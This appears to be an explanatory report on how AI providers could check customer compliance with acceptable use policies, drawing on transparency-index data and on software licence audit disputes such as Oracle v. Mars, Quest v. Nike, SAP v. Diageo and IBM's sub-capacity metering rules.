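# How AI providers could verify that API and enterprise customers obey acceptable use terms

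## What customers promise and what a provider can check

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large AI models under contracts that include an acceptable use policy, which prohibits uses such as writing malware or secretly tracking people. Buyers agree to the policy at sign-up, but the seller can often only partly check whether they follow it.

The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. An API customer is a business or developer whose software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call another. An enterprise customer is an organisation that buys access under a negotiated contract, directly or through a cloud company. Both kinds of customer may have end users, the people who use a product that an API customer has built on the model. End users may never have heard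 of the provider.

Software vendors have faced a version of this problem for decades and have four main tools for it. An audit clause in the licence lets the vendor inspect the customer's records or systems. Under self-certification, the customer measures its own compliance and signs the result. Some vendors send in an outside auditor to measure compliance. Some products include telemetry, which sends data about their use back to the vendor.

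These tools suit software licences because a licence usually limits the number of copies or users, which an inspector can count. An acceptable use policy mostly concerns purposes, which are much harder to inspect. For example, a customer that asks a model to sort a list of names, addresses and arrival times could be a courier firm or a stalker, and an inventory of its servers would look the same in both cases.

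### Routes of access

The simplest route is the provider's own API. The customer's software sends a prompt to the provider, which runs the model on machines it controls and returns the response. The provider therefore handles the full text of every prompt and response, and it knows which account sent each prompt and when. It does not know which end user is involved unless the customer passes on an identifier, and it cannot see what happens to the response after delivery.

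Providers use this position for abuse monitoring, in which software or people check prompts and responses for forbidden use. Much of the software consists of classifiers, programs that score a piece of text or a series of requests for signs of a violation. Classifiers make mistakes, including false positives, in which they flag legitimate use. A provider can look back only at what it has kept. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, so a classifier can still score the text during processing, but nobody can review it later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for what it calls Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to need special retention and monitoring rules.

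Many enterprise customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rather than directly from the model's maker. The cloud company, which may not be the maker, then holds the account and the traffic. What the maker can see depends on its contract with the cloud company, and these contracts are mostly private. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers and noted that such contracts often include use restrictions. It was unclear how far they changed the maker's published policy.

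Resellers add another layer between a provider and the businesses using its model. They include software firms that build the model into their own products, so the provider sees one account that mixes requests from businesses it has never dealt with. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers (the firms that put a model to work) about how much those firms use their models and for what, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM lacks this information partly because anyone can download its flagship model and run it elsewhere.

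The last route is a closed network, where the model runs on machines cut off from the public internet, often for a government. By default, the provider sees only what the customer chooses to report.

What a provider can check depends heavily on who hosts the model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a nonprofit's review of what 13 organisations publish, concluded that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. That seems right for broad statistics but is less convincing for enforcement, because identifying a customer who breaks the rules usually means examining that customer's text. Klyman (2024) argued that enforcing a policy may require close monitoring of users, which risks their privacy where data protection is weak, or more refusals of harmless requests.

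### What would prove a breach

Klyman divided the clauses in these policies into bans on kinds of content, kinds of activity and whole industries. For checking compliance, it is more useful to sort them by the evidence that would show whether a customer broke them.

A provider can check compliance with some clauses by reading what its model wrote. The major platforms generally forbid customers to create malware or code that exploits security flaws, according to TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a trade-press overview from 2026. If a model writes working ransomware and the provider keeps logs, the proof is in those logs. Even then, a violation may be disputed, since a security team testing its own network may ask for the same exploit as a criminal.

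Other clauses depend on who the customer is. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic's terms bar use of its services in certain regions. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes a report like this on each company in its Transparency Index. A prompt about depreciation schedules breaks the regional rule if it comes from a barred country, but it reads the same as one from a permitted country. A company register or a payment record would settle the case. In a know-your-customer check, the provider collects that kind of evidence and verifies who the customer is, and sometimes its stated purpose, before granting access.

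The hardest clauses to check are those that forbid a purpose, because the text itself can look innocent. One heading in Anthropic's policy, in the version that Stanford CRFM used for 2025, forbids use for "Criminal Justice, Law Enforcement, Censorship or Surveillance Purposes". Google's policy, when Klyman surveyed it, ruled out "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Translating phone transcripts and matching names across two spreadsheets are ordinary office tasks, but a surveillance unit does both too. The prompt doesn't show whether the people on the list agreed to be there. A provider might grow suspicious of an account that sends thousands of transcripts a day, but call centres do the same, so acting on volume alone would produce many false positives.

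Compliance with a few clauses depends on what customers do with a response after they receive it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, told customers in guidelines that Klyman quotes not to post generated text automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The provider could not establish a breach of that rule by reading the traffic, because someone would have to find the posts. Anthropic bans customers from using its model's outputs to train another model. It cannot see the training, but a very large run of uniform requests may reveal it.

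The published clause may not be the one that binds a particular customer. Anthropic's policy allows it to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their mission and legal authority, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. Klyman thought firms in restricted industries, such as weapons manufacturers, might also be negotiating permissive contracts while regulators and the public assumed that the published policy applied. An outsider who discovers a use that the published policy forbids therefore cannot be sure that it breaches the customer's contract.

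### What the terms let a provider do

Customers usually make their promises in two documents, a contract and a separate policy that the contract refers to. Changing the contract requires both sides to agree, but the provider can rewrite the policy on its own at any time, as TechTarget points out. A customer's obligations can therefore grow without a new signature.

Anthropic's policy states that its trust and safety team will run detection and monitoring, and that the company may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it learns of a violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (updated January 2026) also mentions warnings and applies these measures to breaches of the commercial terms and the rules on supported regions. The company's milder options include adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that steers a model's behaviour, and removing a model's ability to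 operate a computer.

OpenAI gave a similar account in 2024, reproduced by Wan and colleagues, in which classifiers and human reviewers look for violations. A user who repeatedly sends forbidden prompts may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also said it investigates anomalies in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. TechTarget reports that large platforms generally filter inputs and outputs, use tools that look for unusual use, and log prompts and file exchanges. It adds that monitoring takes staff and skills that a provider may lack.

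All of these powers act on the account or the traffic, whereas an audit clause would let the provider inspect the customer's own systems. The enforcement measures that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in these documents do not include one. TechTarget's list of the usual contents of an AI contract does not include a right to inspect the customer either. The closest item, on security and compliance, helps customers make sure that the provider follows data protection rules. This is weak evidence about any single company's terms, and some negotiated contracts may well contain audit rights, but it does suggest that providers do not rely on them much.

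A vendor whose software runs on the customer's premises needs the customer's permission to inspect how it is used. A provider that hosts its own model already holds some of the evidence and can cut off service at once, so an audit clause would add little to enforcing a ban on malware. It would add most for clauses about the customer's purpose, and where another company hosts the model.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

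The Transparency Index is the best comparison of what companies publish. Its third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two indicators cover enforcement of the acceptable use policy. A company earns one point for disclosing its enforcement methods and another for disclosing enforcement statistics. Both are fairly easy to earn, and a company that openly reported doing no enforcement would get both. For the first point, a reasonable effort to describe how the company detects, reviews and responds to violations is enough, but a single line reserving the right to close accounts is not.

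Wan and colleagues group these two indicators with three others on acceptable use, and report each company's score for the group.

| Company | Score on the five acceptable-use indicators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 80% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 60% |
| Meta | 40% |
| Average | 69% |

All 13 companies earned the two points for stating who may use the model and for what, which raises the average. On the other three indicators, two on enforcement and one on regional differences in policy, they together earned 19 of a possible 39 points. Meta therefore earned nothing for enforcement, and OpenAI and the others on 60% earned at most one of the two enforcement points. Microsoft declined to take part. One of the companies that declined, which the Index does not name, argued that such transparency is not appropriate for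 firms focused on enterprise customers.

In the first edition, in 2023, three of ten companies disclosed how they enforced their policies, and Klyman reported that only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The indicators and the companies have changed since, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI, however, clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. Wan and colleagues compared its detailed 2024 account with the document it published with its o3 model in 2025, which included little more than a statement that the model can refuse to call an image tool when a prompt may break the rules. OpenAI may have been enforcing its policies as much as before, but outsiders had less information to judge by.

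Stanford CRFM credited Anthropic, the only company with full marks, for reporting 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. About one ban in twenty led to an appeal, and about 3% of appeals succeeded. These rates could mean that false positives are rare, that most people do not bother to appeal, or that the appeals process is strict. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts. Such a total does not show how many of the accounts belonged to businesses, and it cannot show how many violations went unnoticed.

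Partnership on AI judged that, in the year to spring 2026, the leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. How common other kinds of misuse are is still unknown.

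McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than disclosure, because the tools for tracking whether users follow such clauses are "severely lacking". They had built a website that generates AI licences with use restrictions, and they analysed 308 licences that people made with it over 14 months. They also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. Of the roughly 650,000 that carried a licence, 12.1% had one that restricts behaviour. These figures show that developers want such clauses. They do not measure how often anyone breaks them, so the claim about missing tools rests on the paper's review of existing methods. (Klyman is an author of this paper and of the Index too, so the sources here are less independent than they look.)

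That review covers three methods borrowed from open-source software: automatic code scanning, manual review, and community reports. Scanning can show that somebody is using a licensed model but is much worse at showing how they use it. McDuff and colleagues also discuss fingerprints and watermarks, hidden marks that could link a model or its output to its maker. They focus mainly on downloadable models, whose makers never see a prompt. An API provider is better placed because it can see prompts, but neither a watermark on a translated transcript nor the provider's own copy would show what the translation was for. Community reports look more promising here, since an employee or a victim may know the purpose when the provider does not.

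## Disputes over audit rights: Oracle and Mars, Quest and Nike, SAP and Diageo

Several customers of business software have fought their vendors in court over audits and unpaid licence fees. Those disputes give a fair idea of what an AI provider could expect if it demanded the right to inspect its customers.

### The steps of a licence audit

In *Software and Data Audits*, Assmus and Vanryckeghem (2019), both lawyers at Mayer Brown, quote a sample contract clause on audits that favours the vendor. It opens with "Upon 10 days' written notice, Licensor may audit your use of the programs." The customer must give "reasonable assistance and access to information" and has 30 days to pay for any use beyond its licence. If it doesn't pay, the vendor can end technical support, the licences or the whole agreement. Assmus and Vanryckeghem object that the notice is short, the scope is wide and the clause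 leaves the rates unclear.

Some audit clauses are milder. Under its contract with the confectionery company Mars, Oracle "may, at its expense, audit Client's use of the Programs", but at most once a year, during business hours, and without unreasonably interfering with Mars's business. Oracle's current standard terms entitle customers to 45 days' notice, according to *Oracle Java audit clause* by the licensing adviser Redress Compliance.

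A vendor begins an audit by sending a letter. Mott's *Surviving Third Party Vendor Software Audits* reproduces one in which the vendor thanks the customer for its business, invokes the audit clause, asks for a reply within three days and proposes to finish the review within 30 days. Assmus and Vanryckeghem say that vendors often describe an audit as a chance to save money and address the letter to someone who deals with their sales staff rather than to the customer's legal department. The request often comes at the end of the vendor's financial quarter.

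The data request and the measurement come next. Mott, a lawyer, describes how one client handled an audit by TIBCO, which makes software that connects other programs and had hired the accounting firm KPMG to do the counting. The client first negotiated a confidentiality agreement that limited what KPMG could examine. It refused to run KPMG's automated scripts, for security reasons, and instead searched its own systems using a list of keywords from KPMG. KPMG then interviewed the client's staff and took screenshots of machines to confirm that the reported software was there. It also asked for a list of machines without TIBCO software and checked a random sample of them. This kind of check can find installations that a customer left out of its report, which an auditor who looked only at the reported machines would miss.

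KPMG's draft report contained only the count. The client had up to 21 business days to comment on it. TIBCO then compared the final count with the licences the client had bought. After that, KPMG withdrew, and TIBCO and the client negotiated a settlement.

The opening claim in such a negotiation can be far above the final price. Assmus and Vanryckeghem write that a reduction of 80% "is not out of bounds", and that a settlement may also include a release from past claims and a grace period before the next audit. Mott describes another case, in which TIBCO sought $22 million from the trading firm GAIN Capital. GAIN disputed KPMG's count and accused TIBCO of fraud, and the two sides settled.

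### Oracle and Mars: servers without the software

Oracle began what it called a licence review of Mars in September 2014. Mars ran some of its systems on VMware, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines that each work like a separate computer. It can also move a virtual machine from one physical server to another. Oracle charged by the processor, and the two companies argued for months over a definition that depended on where Oracle's programs were "installed and/or running", according to Mondaq's *VMware virtualization and the Oracle audit*.

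Oracle argued, roughly, that its database could end up on any server that VMware managed, so all of those servers needed a licence. It made this claim for customers using VMware version 5.1 or later, and it asked Mars for data on servers and clusters (groups of servers that work together) that ran no Oracle software. Mars replied that such machines were "not probative of Mars' use of Oracle software" and that the audit clause covered only use. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, quotes the letters and takes Mars's side.

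Mars seems to have had the better argument about the wording, since a server that might run a program next month is not using it now. But Oracle had trouble measuring use, because virtual machines move between servers and an inspection on one day can miss a server that ran the database the day before. Checking a random sample of the other servers, or the logs of where each virtual machine had run, might have solved this without a licence fee for every server.

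Mars cooperated with the rest of the audit. It handed over 233,089 pages of documents at its own expense, according to CIO's *What does an Oracle audit look like*, a trade-press report on the court papers. Oracle still issued breach notices and threatened to terminate the licence in 30 days. Under the contract, Oracle could terminate only for a material breach, after giving Mars written notice and a chance to fix the breach. Mars argued that it had committed no breach and Oracle had broken the contract by threatening to end it.

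In October 2015 Mars asked a San Francisco court to declare that it was right and to stop Oracle from terminating its licence. Mars dropped the case in December, before the court had ruled on the virtualisation argument. Neither company would comment, but CIO took the withdrawal as a likely sign of a settlement. Dave Welch of House of Brick, a consultancy, wrote on his blog that if Oracle had a sound legal basis it would have tested the point in court years earlier. The lack of a test case may suggest that Oracle's position was weak, but companies also settle to save money and keep customers, and Mars was the one that withdrew.

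Oracle made the same argument in a Belgian dispute, which Assmus and Vanryckeghem outline. The customer's side replied that Oracle's policy on virtual machines was not an enforceable part of the contract, and pointed to a previous audit. Mondaq's *Oracle's newest Java audit demand* reports that Oracle has continued to ask customers for data on machines without its software, most recently in reviews of Java licences.

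Mars was unusual in suing. Robert Scott, a lawyer who advises audited companies, told CIO that Oracle had sent Mars its standard letters and that fear of Oracle keeps most customers from resisting.

### Quest and Nike: access without use

Quest Software makes tools for managing databases. According to Quest Software's *Complaint* (2018), filed in an Oregon federal court that April, an audit in January 2017 showed that Nike had installed far more copies than it had paid for. Quest also accused Nike of unlocking some programs with pirated keys, which it said leave a trace on the machine. Nike denied this.

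*Nike hit back at Quest* (Gibbons, 2018), an article on a software licensing site, examines Nike's counterclaim. Quest had billed Nike $15,646,191.55, but Nike calculated that it owed $348,664.74. Quest's figure included four years of interest, fees for free and trial versions, and triple charges for the allegedly pirated software. It also included licences for everyone with access to a server that held Quest's programs, even if they had never opened one.

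Nike had to pay if it had "caused or permitted access to or use of the System" by people without authorisation. Quest relied on the word "access". Nike relied on the end of the same clause, which set the payment by the number of "unauthorized users", and argued that a user is someone who has run the program. Nike's security investigators, for example, needed to get into those servers but had no reason to open Quest's tools.

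There is an argument for each reading. The phrase "access to or use of" would be odd if access alone never counted, but it is also odd to charge a per-user fee for people who don't use the software.

Nike let Deloitte, the outside auditor, run scripts on its systems before anyone had discussed whom to count. The scripts listed everyone with permission to access the servers, which favoured Quest. Nike realised this only after seeing the results, and then made its own count of people who had run the software. Gibbons thought Nike should have checked the scripts first and run them itself.

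Quest put further pressure on Nike in December 2017, when it refused to renew maintenance, including security updates, because the compliance process was still open. Nike said it had already offered to pay what it owed. According to the trial lawyer Mechell, the companies later settled on confidential terms, so no court decided who counts as a user.

Quest also had a dispute with Fairview Health Services, a hospital group that told Quest in December 2019 it would not renew its maintenance contract. Quest then audited Fairview, counted 69,064 more licences in use than the 38,081 Fairview had bought, and asked for $4,183,178.85. The two sides disagreed about which accounts to count. They also disagreed about which contract applied, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explained in *Fairview Health Servs. v. Quest Software, Inc* (2021). Under the 2004 agreement, Quest would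 invoice Fairview for the missing licences, while the 2013 version specified the current list price plus extra fees. Quest argued that Fairview had accepted the newer terms by signing purchase quotations that referred to them. The court denied both sides' early motions and did not decide what Fairview owed. AI customers face a similar difficulty when a contract refers to a use policy that the provider can rewrite.

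### SAP and Diageo: use through another program

The English High Court did reach a judgment in SAP's case against Diageo, the drinks company. Since 2004, Diageo had licensed mySAP ERP, a software suite that runs stock, finance and staff records. It paid according to the number of "Named Users", people with permission to use the software directly or indirectly. By November 2015 it had paid between £50 million and £61 million.

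From about 2011, Diageo built two new systems on Salesforce's platform. Connect let Diageo's customers order drinks online instead of phoning a call centre, and Gen2 was for its sales representatives. Both exchanged data with the SAP suite through SAP PI, a messaging product that Diageo paid for separately by volume.

SAP argued that the people using these systems were using its software and needed licences, and it claimed £54,503,578 in extra fees. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP, against Diageo in indirect licensing case*, SAP counted 5,800 customers and demanded £9,400 for each professional-level user. Multiplying those numbers gives about £54.5 million, which seems to account for nearly the whole claim.

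In February 2017 Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled for SAP on liability. The contract did not define "use" or "access", so she gave both their ordinary meaning. Use meant the "application or manipulation" of the software, and access meant "acquiring visibility of, or connection to" it. She held that customers used or accessed the SAP suite when they placed orders in Connect, because doing so sent messages to the suite and returned data from it. She rejected Diageo's argument that its payments for SAP PI already covered such traffic.

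A customer who phoned in the same order, however, needed no licence, because the call-centre employee who typed it in was the user. When Diageo replaced that employee with a web page, the customers became users themselves, and thousands of them were unlicensed. Kemp IT Law's *Indirect Software Licensing* (2020) explains that the judge distinguished the two cases on this ground.

SAP won its argument about fees, but the judge left the amount for a later stage. She found that none of the contract's user categories fitted the Connect customers and refused to price them as professional users. SAP had also sought an injunction giving it access to Diageo's software and equipment to verify usage. RPC's *Software licensing* (2017) reports that she refused it because Diageo had already supplied the usage information that the agreement required.

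In *SAP wins major lawsuit based on indirect use and named user license* (2017), the technology lawyer Barry Sookman criticizes the ruling. He argues that the contract could equally have meant that Diageo owed more only if it exceeded the number of users in the listed categories. He also objected that the judge's reading would let SAP invent a new category of use and set a price for it afterwards. The objection has force because such ordering portals were not generally available when the parties signed in 2004. The judge, however, considered the wording clear enough to rule out arguments about commercial value.

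SAP had pursued such "indirect access" claims for years and often settled them for a small fraction of the amount demanded, according to Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP and Other SAP Products* (2017). The law firm expected the Diageo judgment to encourage more audits. SAP also sought $600 million from the brewer AB InBev, and the two companies settled. But the Diageo ruling upset customers so much that SAP softened its licensing slightly, as Computerworld's *SAP settles licensing dispute* reports. SAP now offers a pricing model that charges for indirect access by the number of transactions or documents processed. Kemp IT Law considered the new model still complex, but counting documents avoids the question of whether a person on a website is a user.

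### Courts and the right to inspect

Inspection is most sensitive when the two companies compete. 118 Data Resource licensed a database to a rival, IDS Data Services. The contract allowed any authorised representative of 118 to enter IDS's premises, on reasonable notice, to check that IDS was complying with the agreement. 118 asked the High Court to enforce this right in 2014, but the court refused.

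Edwin Coe's *IP audit clauses no longer enforceable* attributes the refusal to a lack of detail in the clause, which did not specify, for example, what 118's representatives could do once inside. The parties also disagreed about what the representatives could check. IDS thought the right covered only how it stored and used the database, while 118 wanted to check the terms on which IDS passed data to others.

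The judge acknowledged that a 118 employee might learn something commercially useful during the visit, but he found nothing in the clause that required 118 to send an independent third party, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The case shows that an audit can put confidential information at risk, but it is not authority for refusing an audit on confidentiality grounds alone.

In another English case, however, Mr Justice Akenhead interpreted an audit clause broadly and rejected a supplier's attempt to withhold confidential documents, as CMS's *Scoping audit clauses* describes. The contract already protected the confidentiality of information disclosed in an audit. Edwin Coe's title therefore seems too strong. Mills & Reeve's *Audit clauses* (2021) draws the narrower lesson that a clause must be very clear before a court will order a customer to submit to it. Terms that protect the customer's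 secrets may make an audit easier to enforce, because they remove one of the customer's better reasons to refuse.

### Audits as a source of revenue

A vendor that finds a shortfall can invoice the customer for it. Assmus and Vanryckeghem call audits "a regular revenue driver for vendors". Robin Fry, a licensing adviser, told Computerworld that big vendors increasingly depend on audits to support income from customers with older systems.

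*Adventures in Audits, Part Two* (Garrou and Maynard, 2023) describes how this incentive affects when vendors audit. A vendor may audit a customer that is about to leave, either to keep it or to collect a last payment. It may also audit when the customer is short of staff or facing a deadline. If the contract allows the vendor to suspend maintenance until the dispute ends, even a minor breach can become expensive for a customer that needs daily support. Quest's audit of Fairview fits the first pattern, although the order of events doesn't prove the motive. A vendor may also have little later opportunity to check a departing customer that keeps perpetual licences.

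Hunton, the law firm where Garrou and Maynard work, adds that an audit settlement can give the vendor a windfall, because courts generally aim to compensate only for actual economic harm. Most of these accounts come from lawyers and advisers who are paid to defend customers and so see the worst audits.

Vendors also have good reasons to want audit rights, because they cannot see what happens on a customer's own machines and software is easy to copy. Quest kept a database of every key it had issued, but pirated keys still circulated online. SCL's *Audit clauses in licences* (2014), written by lawyers who had just defeated an audit clause on behalf of IDS, accepts that audits help a licensor check that it is receiving the right royalties. Mills & Reeve note that the prospect of an inspection may deter breaches. Customers also often have too few licences. Nike admitted owing nearly $350,000,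 and SAP won on liability. According to Mott, over 50% of audits end with the customer paying for extra licences, though some of those customers may have paid just to end the dispute.

Audits are common, at least among large organisations. Flexera surveyed 512 professionals who manage technology assets, recruited from an independent panel, and over half worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Flexera sells tools for managing licences, so it benefits when companies worry about audits. According to its *Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges* (2026), 48% reported an audit in the past year, and 44% said they had spent more than $1 million on audits over three years. Microsoft was the most frequent auditor. The share naming Oracle rose from 24% to 38% in a year, and the share naming Adobe from 24% to 32%, according to Channel Insider's *Flexera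 Report Finds AI Spend Rising as ITAM Visibility Lags*. Mott had earlier listed Adobe as having phased out audits in most markets, so a vendor that cuts back on audits may later resume them.

There is less evidence on how customers react. Mott reports that 75% of respondents admit that fear of an audit makes them more likely to buy too many licences, but does not name the survey or its sponsor. The figure also doesn't measure how much customers overspend. Assmus and Vanryckeghem give a different reason for surplus licences, that a customer's technology or business changes after it buys. If fear of audits does lead customers to buy too many licences, vendors gain revenue from the threat of an audit even when they don't carry one out.

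Customers that take care to comply may still not feel safe from audit claims. Mondaq's *Audit customer sues Quest alleging predatory audit tactics* describes a complaint by HealthEquity, whose subsidiary WageWorks had bought many extra licences from Quest and asked it how to stay compliant. HealthEquity alleges that the companies followed Quest's advice, assigned each user a key, and faced another claim a few years later.

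An AI provider has nearly the opposite incentive. If it finds a customer using its model for a forbidden purpose, the usual remedy is to restrict or close the account, which costs the provider income. Customers therefore have less reason to fear invented breaches. The greater danger is that a provider will avoid looking closely at its largest accounts.

### Contract terms for AI audits

An AI audit clause should list the specific records the provider can inspect. For a customer suspected of building a surveillance tool, these might include the standing instructions it gives the model, its description of the product and its contracts with the organisations that use it. "Compliance with this agreement" is too vague a scope, as 118 discovered, and a right to inspect all of a customer's systems would risk the kind of argument Mars had with Oracle. The provider also needs a way to find what the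 customer has left out. One reasonable method is to randomly sample the customer's projects or departments, as auditors did with servers in the TIBCO audit.

Confidentiality matters more for AI than for most licence audits because the prompts a hospital's doctors write may reveal far more about patients than a server count does. AI providers also sell their own applications, so they may compete with the customers they audit. A contract could require an independent auditor to examine the material on the customer's premises, show the customer a draft report, and tell the provider only whether there was a breach and of which clause. The customer should also be able to test any script before running it, which Nike did not do.

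Notice periods are harder to carry over to AI contracts. A company with 10 or 45 days' warning can't easily hide a thousand installations that its business depends on, but it could delete the records of a forbidden project in an afternoon. An AI contract would need to require the customer to keep certain records from the start. The provider would also want the power to suspend access immediately in an emergency. That power would need limits, because a provider could threaten suspension to win an argument about the audit, much as Nike accused Quest of doing with maintenance.

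The definition of a breach needs the most work. Nike and Quest could not agree on whether the ability to use a program counted as use, and the parties to an AI contract could likewise disagree about whether a product that could track people, but never has, breaches the terms. An API customer's end users reach the model through other software, as Diageo's customers reached SAP's, so the contract should specify when the API customer is responsible for what those users do. Nike also argued that its contract permitted whatever it did not forbid, and pointed to stricter terms that Quest had agreed with another customer. If a provider negotiates exceptions for some customers, the others could make the same argument.

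If Diageo accidentally overused SAP's software, its contract required it to stop at once and negotiate fair compensation with SAP. It would owe full fees only if the problem kept recurring. An AI provider could similarly give customers time to correct honest mistakes and reserve termination for deliberate or repeated misuse. Compensation would be a poor remedy for many AI breaches, though. Diageo could cover SAP's loss by buying more licences, but if a customer uses a model to track people without their consent, paying the provider does nothing for the people harmed.

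## Self-measurement and outside auditors: IBM's licence metering

Oracle wanted Mars to license every server that its database might one day run on. IBM's customers can also resize or move virtual machines at any time, but IBM offers them a way to pay less. By default, a customer must license every active core in the machine that an IBM program runs on, which IBM calls "full capacity" licensing. (A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and a large server has dozens.) Under the cheaper "sub-capacity" option, a customer that measures its own use with an IBM-approved tool and keeps the results pays only for the cores available to the virtual machine. The discount gives customers a reason to keep records that could later count against them.

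### What the customer must do

IBM's *International Passport Advantage Agreement* (2024) sets out the current conditions. The customer must install the IBM License Metric Tool (ILMT), or another tool that IBM has approved, within 90 days of first deploying an eligible program. The customer must also run a report at least once a quarter, keep each report for at least two years, give it to IBM on request, and appoint someone with the authority to resolve discrepancies. Separately, every customer, including those paying for full capacity, must prepare a yearly report of the IBM programs it has deployed and give it to IBM within 30 days of a request.

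ILMT is free. IBM (2022) explains how it works in a guide to its licensing tools. The customer installs a small agent program on each machine that runs IBM software, which sends measurements to a central server that the customer also runs. ILMT recognises newer IBM programs by identification tags that IBM puts in their files. It records how many cores each program could use and reports the peak. One of the customer's employees then corrects any mistakes in how ILMT classified the software, reviews the totals and generates a digitally signed "audit snapshot" for the archive. Unlike telemetry, the snapshot normally stays with the customer until IBM asks for it.

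The peak matters because IBM charges for the capacity a program could use, even if it uses less. A virtual machine that grows from 8 cores to 16 for one afternoon needs licences for 16, and the customer must buy them before the increase. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Terms and Conditions* rules out averaging and grace periods. IBM says it requires regular reports because it "assumes much more risk" when customers can change capacity on the fly. It used to let some small companies count by hand, but stopped accepting such exceptions in May 2023.

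### A 64-core server

IBM prices many of its programs in processor value units (PVUs), calculated by multiplying the number of cores by a rating for the type of processor. IBM's *Processor Value Units (PVUs)* (2024) lists a rating of 70 per core for AMD's EPYC processors and for modern Intel Xeon processors in servers with up to two sockets (processor slots). The Xeon rating rises to 100 in servers with four sockets and 120 in larger ones.

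Suppose a server has 64 cores rated at 70, and an IBM program runs in a virtual machine with 8 of them.

| State of the customer's records | Cores counted | Units per core | Units to license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 8 | 70 | 560 |
| Reports that lack hardware data | 8 | 120 | 960 |
| No valid reports | 64 | 70 | 4,480 |

The customer owes eight times as much without valid reports, although the program is doing the same work. The middle row shows a common mistake, which is failing to connect ILMT to the software that manages the virtual machines. Without that connection, ILMT can't identify the processor type, so it applies the highest rating. Missing data therefore raises the bill, and a customer gains nothing by leaving the connection out.

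The difference can be larger still when a customer's virtual machines move around a group of servers. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Compliance* describes full capacity as the peak for "the server/server cluster", so the customer may have to license the whole group. Oracle demanded something similar from Mars, but an IBM customer can avoid this by keeping records.

### When cheating pays

A customer gains by cheating only if the saving exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

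saving > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty here means everything the customer must pay if IBM catches it, including the licences it should have bought. This assumes the customer carefully calculates whether breaking the terms is worth the risk, which most companies don't do, but it shows which terms of the bargain matter.

Suppose the virtual machine in the example has 16 cores, but the customer falsifies its report to show 8 and so avoids paying for 560 units. If IBM finds out and charges only for the missing licences, the customer pays what it would have owed anyway, so cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. IBM's ordinary charges for excess use are not much harsher. Under the 2024 agreement, the customer pays current prices for the excess, support fees for as long as the excess lasted (up to two years), and any other charges identified during the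 check.

The loss of sub-capacity pricing is a much stronger deterrent. IBM warns in its tools guide that partial or compromised snapshots can lead to full-capacity charges. The customer in the example would then need 4,480 units and, having already bought 560, would owe 3,920 more. Ignoring support fees and price changes, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 560/3,920, or about 14%.

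Two things weaken this deterrent. First, the customer might bargain the claim down by 80%, which Assmus and Vanryckeghem thought possible in licence audits generally. It would then pay 784 units if caught, so cheating would save it money on average if the chance of detection were below about 71%. Second, the penalty depends on how much of the server the customer leaves idle. A customer that uses 60 of the 64 cores and reports 52 also saves 560 units, but being charged for full capacity would cost it only 840 more. Cheating would save this customer money on average if the chance of detection were below 67%.

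The penalty also doesn't depend on intent. A company that forgot to install ILMT owes the same 4,480 units as one that hid its servers. IBM executives told the research firm Forrester in the early 2010s that few customers were indifferent to their obligations. According to Forrester's *Reunion Special*, they blamed other shortfalls on a loss of control over where software ran. For these customers, the threat of full-capacity charges is mainly a reason to spend money on good records.

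### Errors and evasion

The digital signature protects a snapshot against later editing, but the customer controls everything that happens before the signature. ILMT cannot measure a machine that has no agent. An employee can also exclude a program from the count, for example because its licence comes bundled with another product, although ILMT requires a written comment explaining why. The agreement forbids customers from altering, omitting or misrepresenting anything in the tools or their reports, but someone still has to detect violations.

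An auditor can find machines missing from ILMT by comparing its list with other records. In its guide to preparing for an audit, IBM (2022) suggests that customers identify all their machines from sources such as staff login directories, antivirus records and network monitoring, and that they collect logs of virtual machines moving between servers. A server that appears in the antivirus records but not in ILMT needs an explanation. A company could falsify its ILMT reports fairly easily, but it would have more trouble making the other records agree with them.

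Honest mistakes seem to be common. IBM acknowledges in the tools guide that clients "often have difficulty" deploying the tools completely and accurately. ITAM Review's *ILMT no longer a Get Out of Jail Free Card*, an article on a trade site for people who manage software licences, lists four typical errors:

- The customer runs an outdated version of ILMT, which can put sub-capacity pricing at risk for all its servers.
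- It misses a server that has IBM software on it.
- Scans fail because a disk is full, a password is wrong or the systems are incompatible.
- Someone assigns a program to the wrong product.

An agent that stopped because its disk was full leaves the same gap in the records as one that an employee switched off. IBM charges for full capacity in either case, so it does not have to determine the cause, but this is hard on careless customers. Customers can report technical problems to IBM support, and the ticket may help them in a later audit, but they must still meet the requirements. IBM reserves the right to check whether the problem was real and whether the customer acted promptly.

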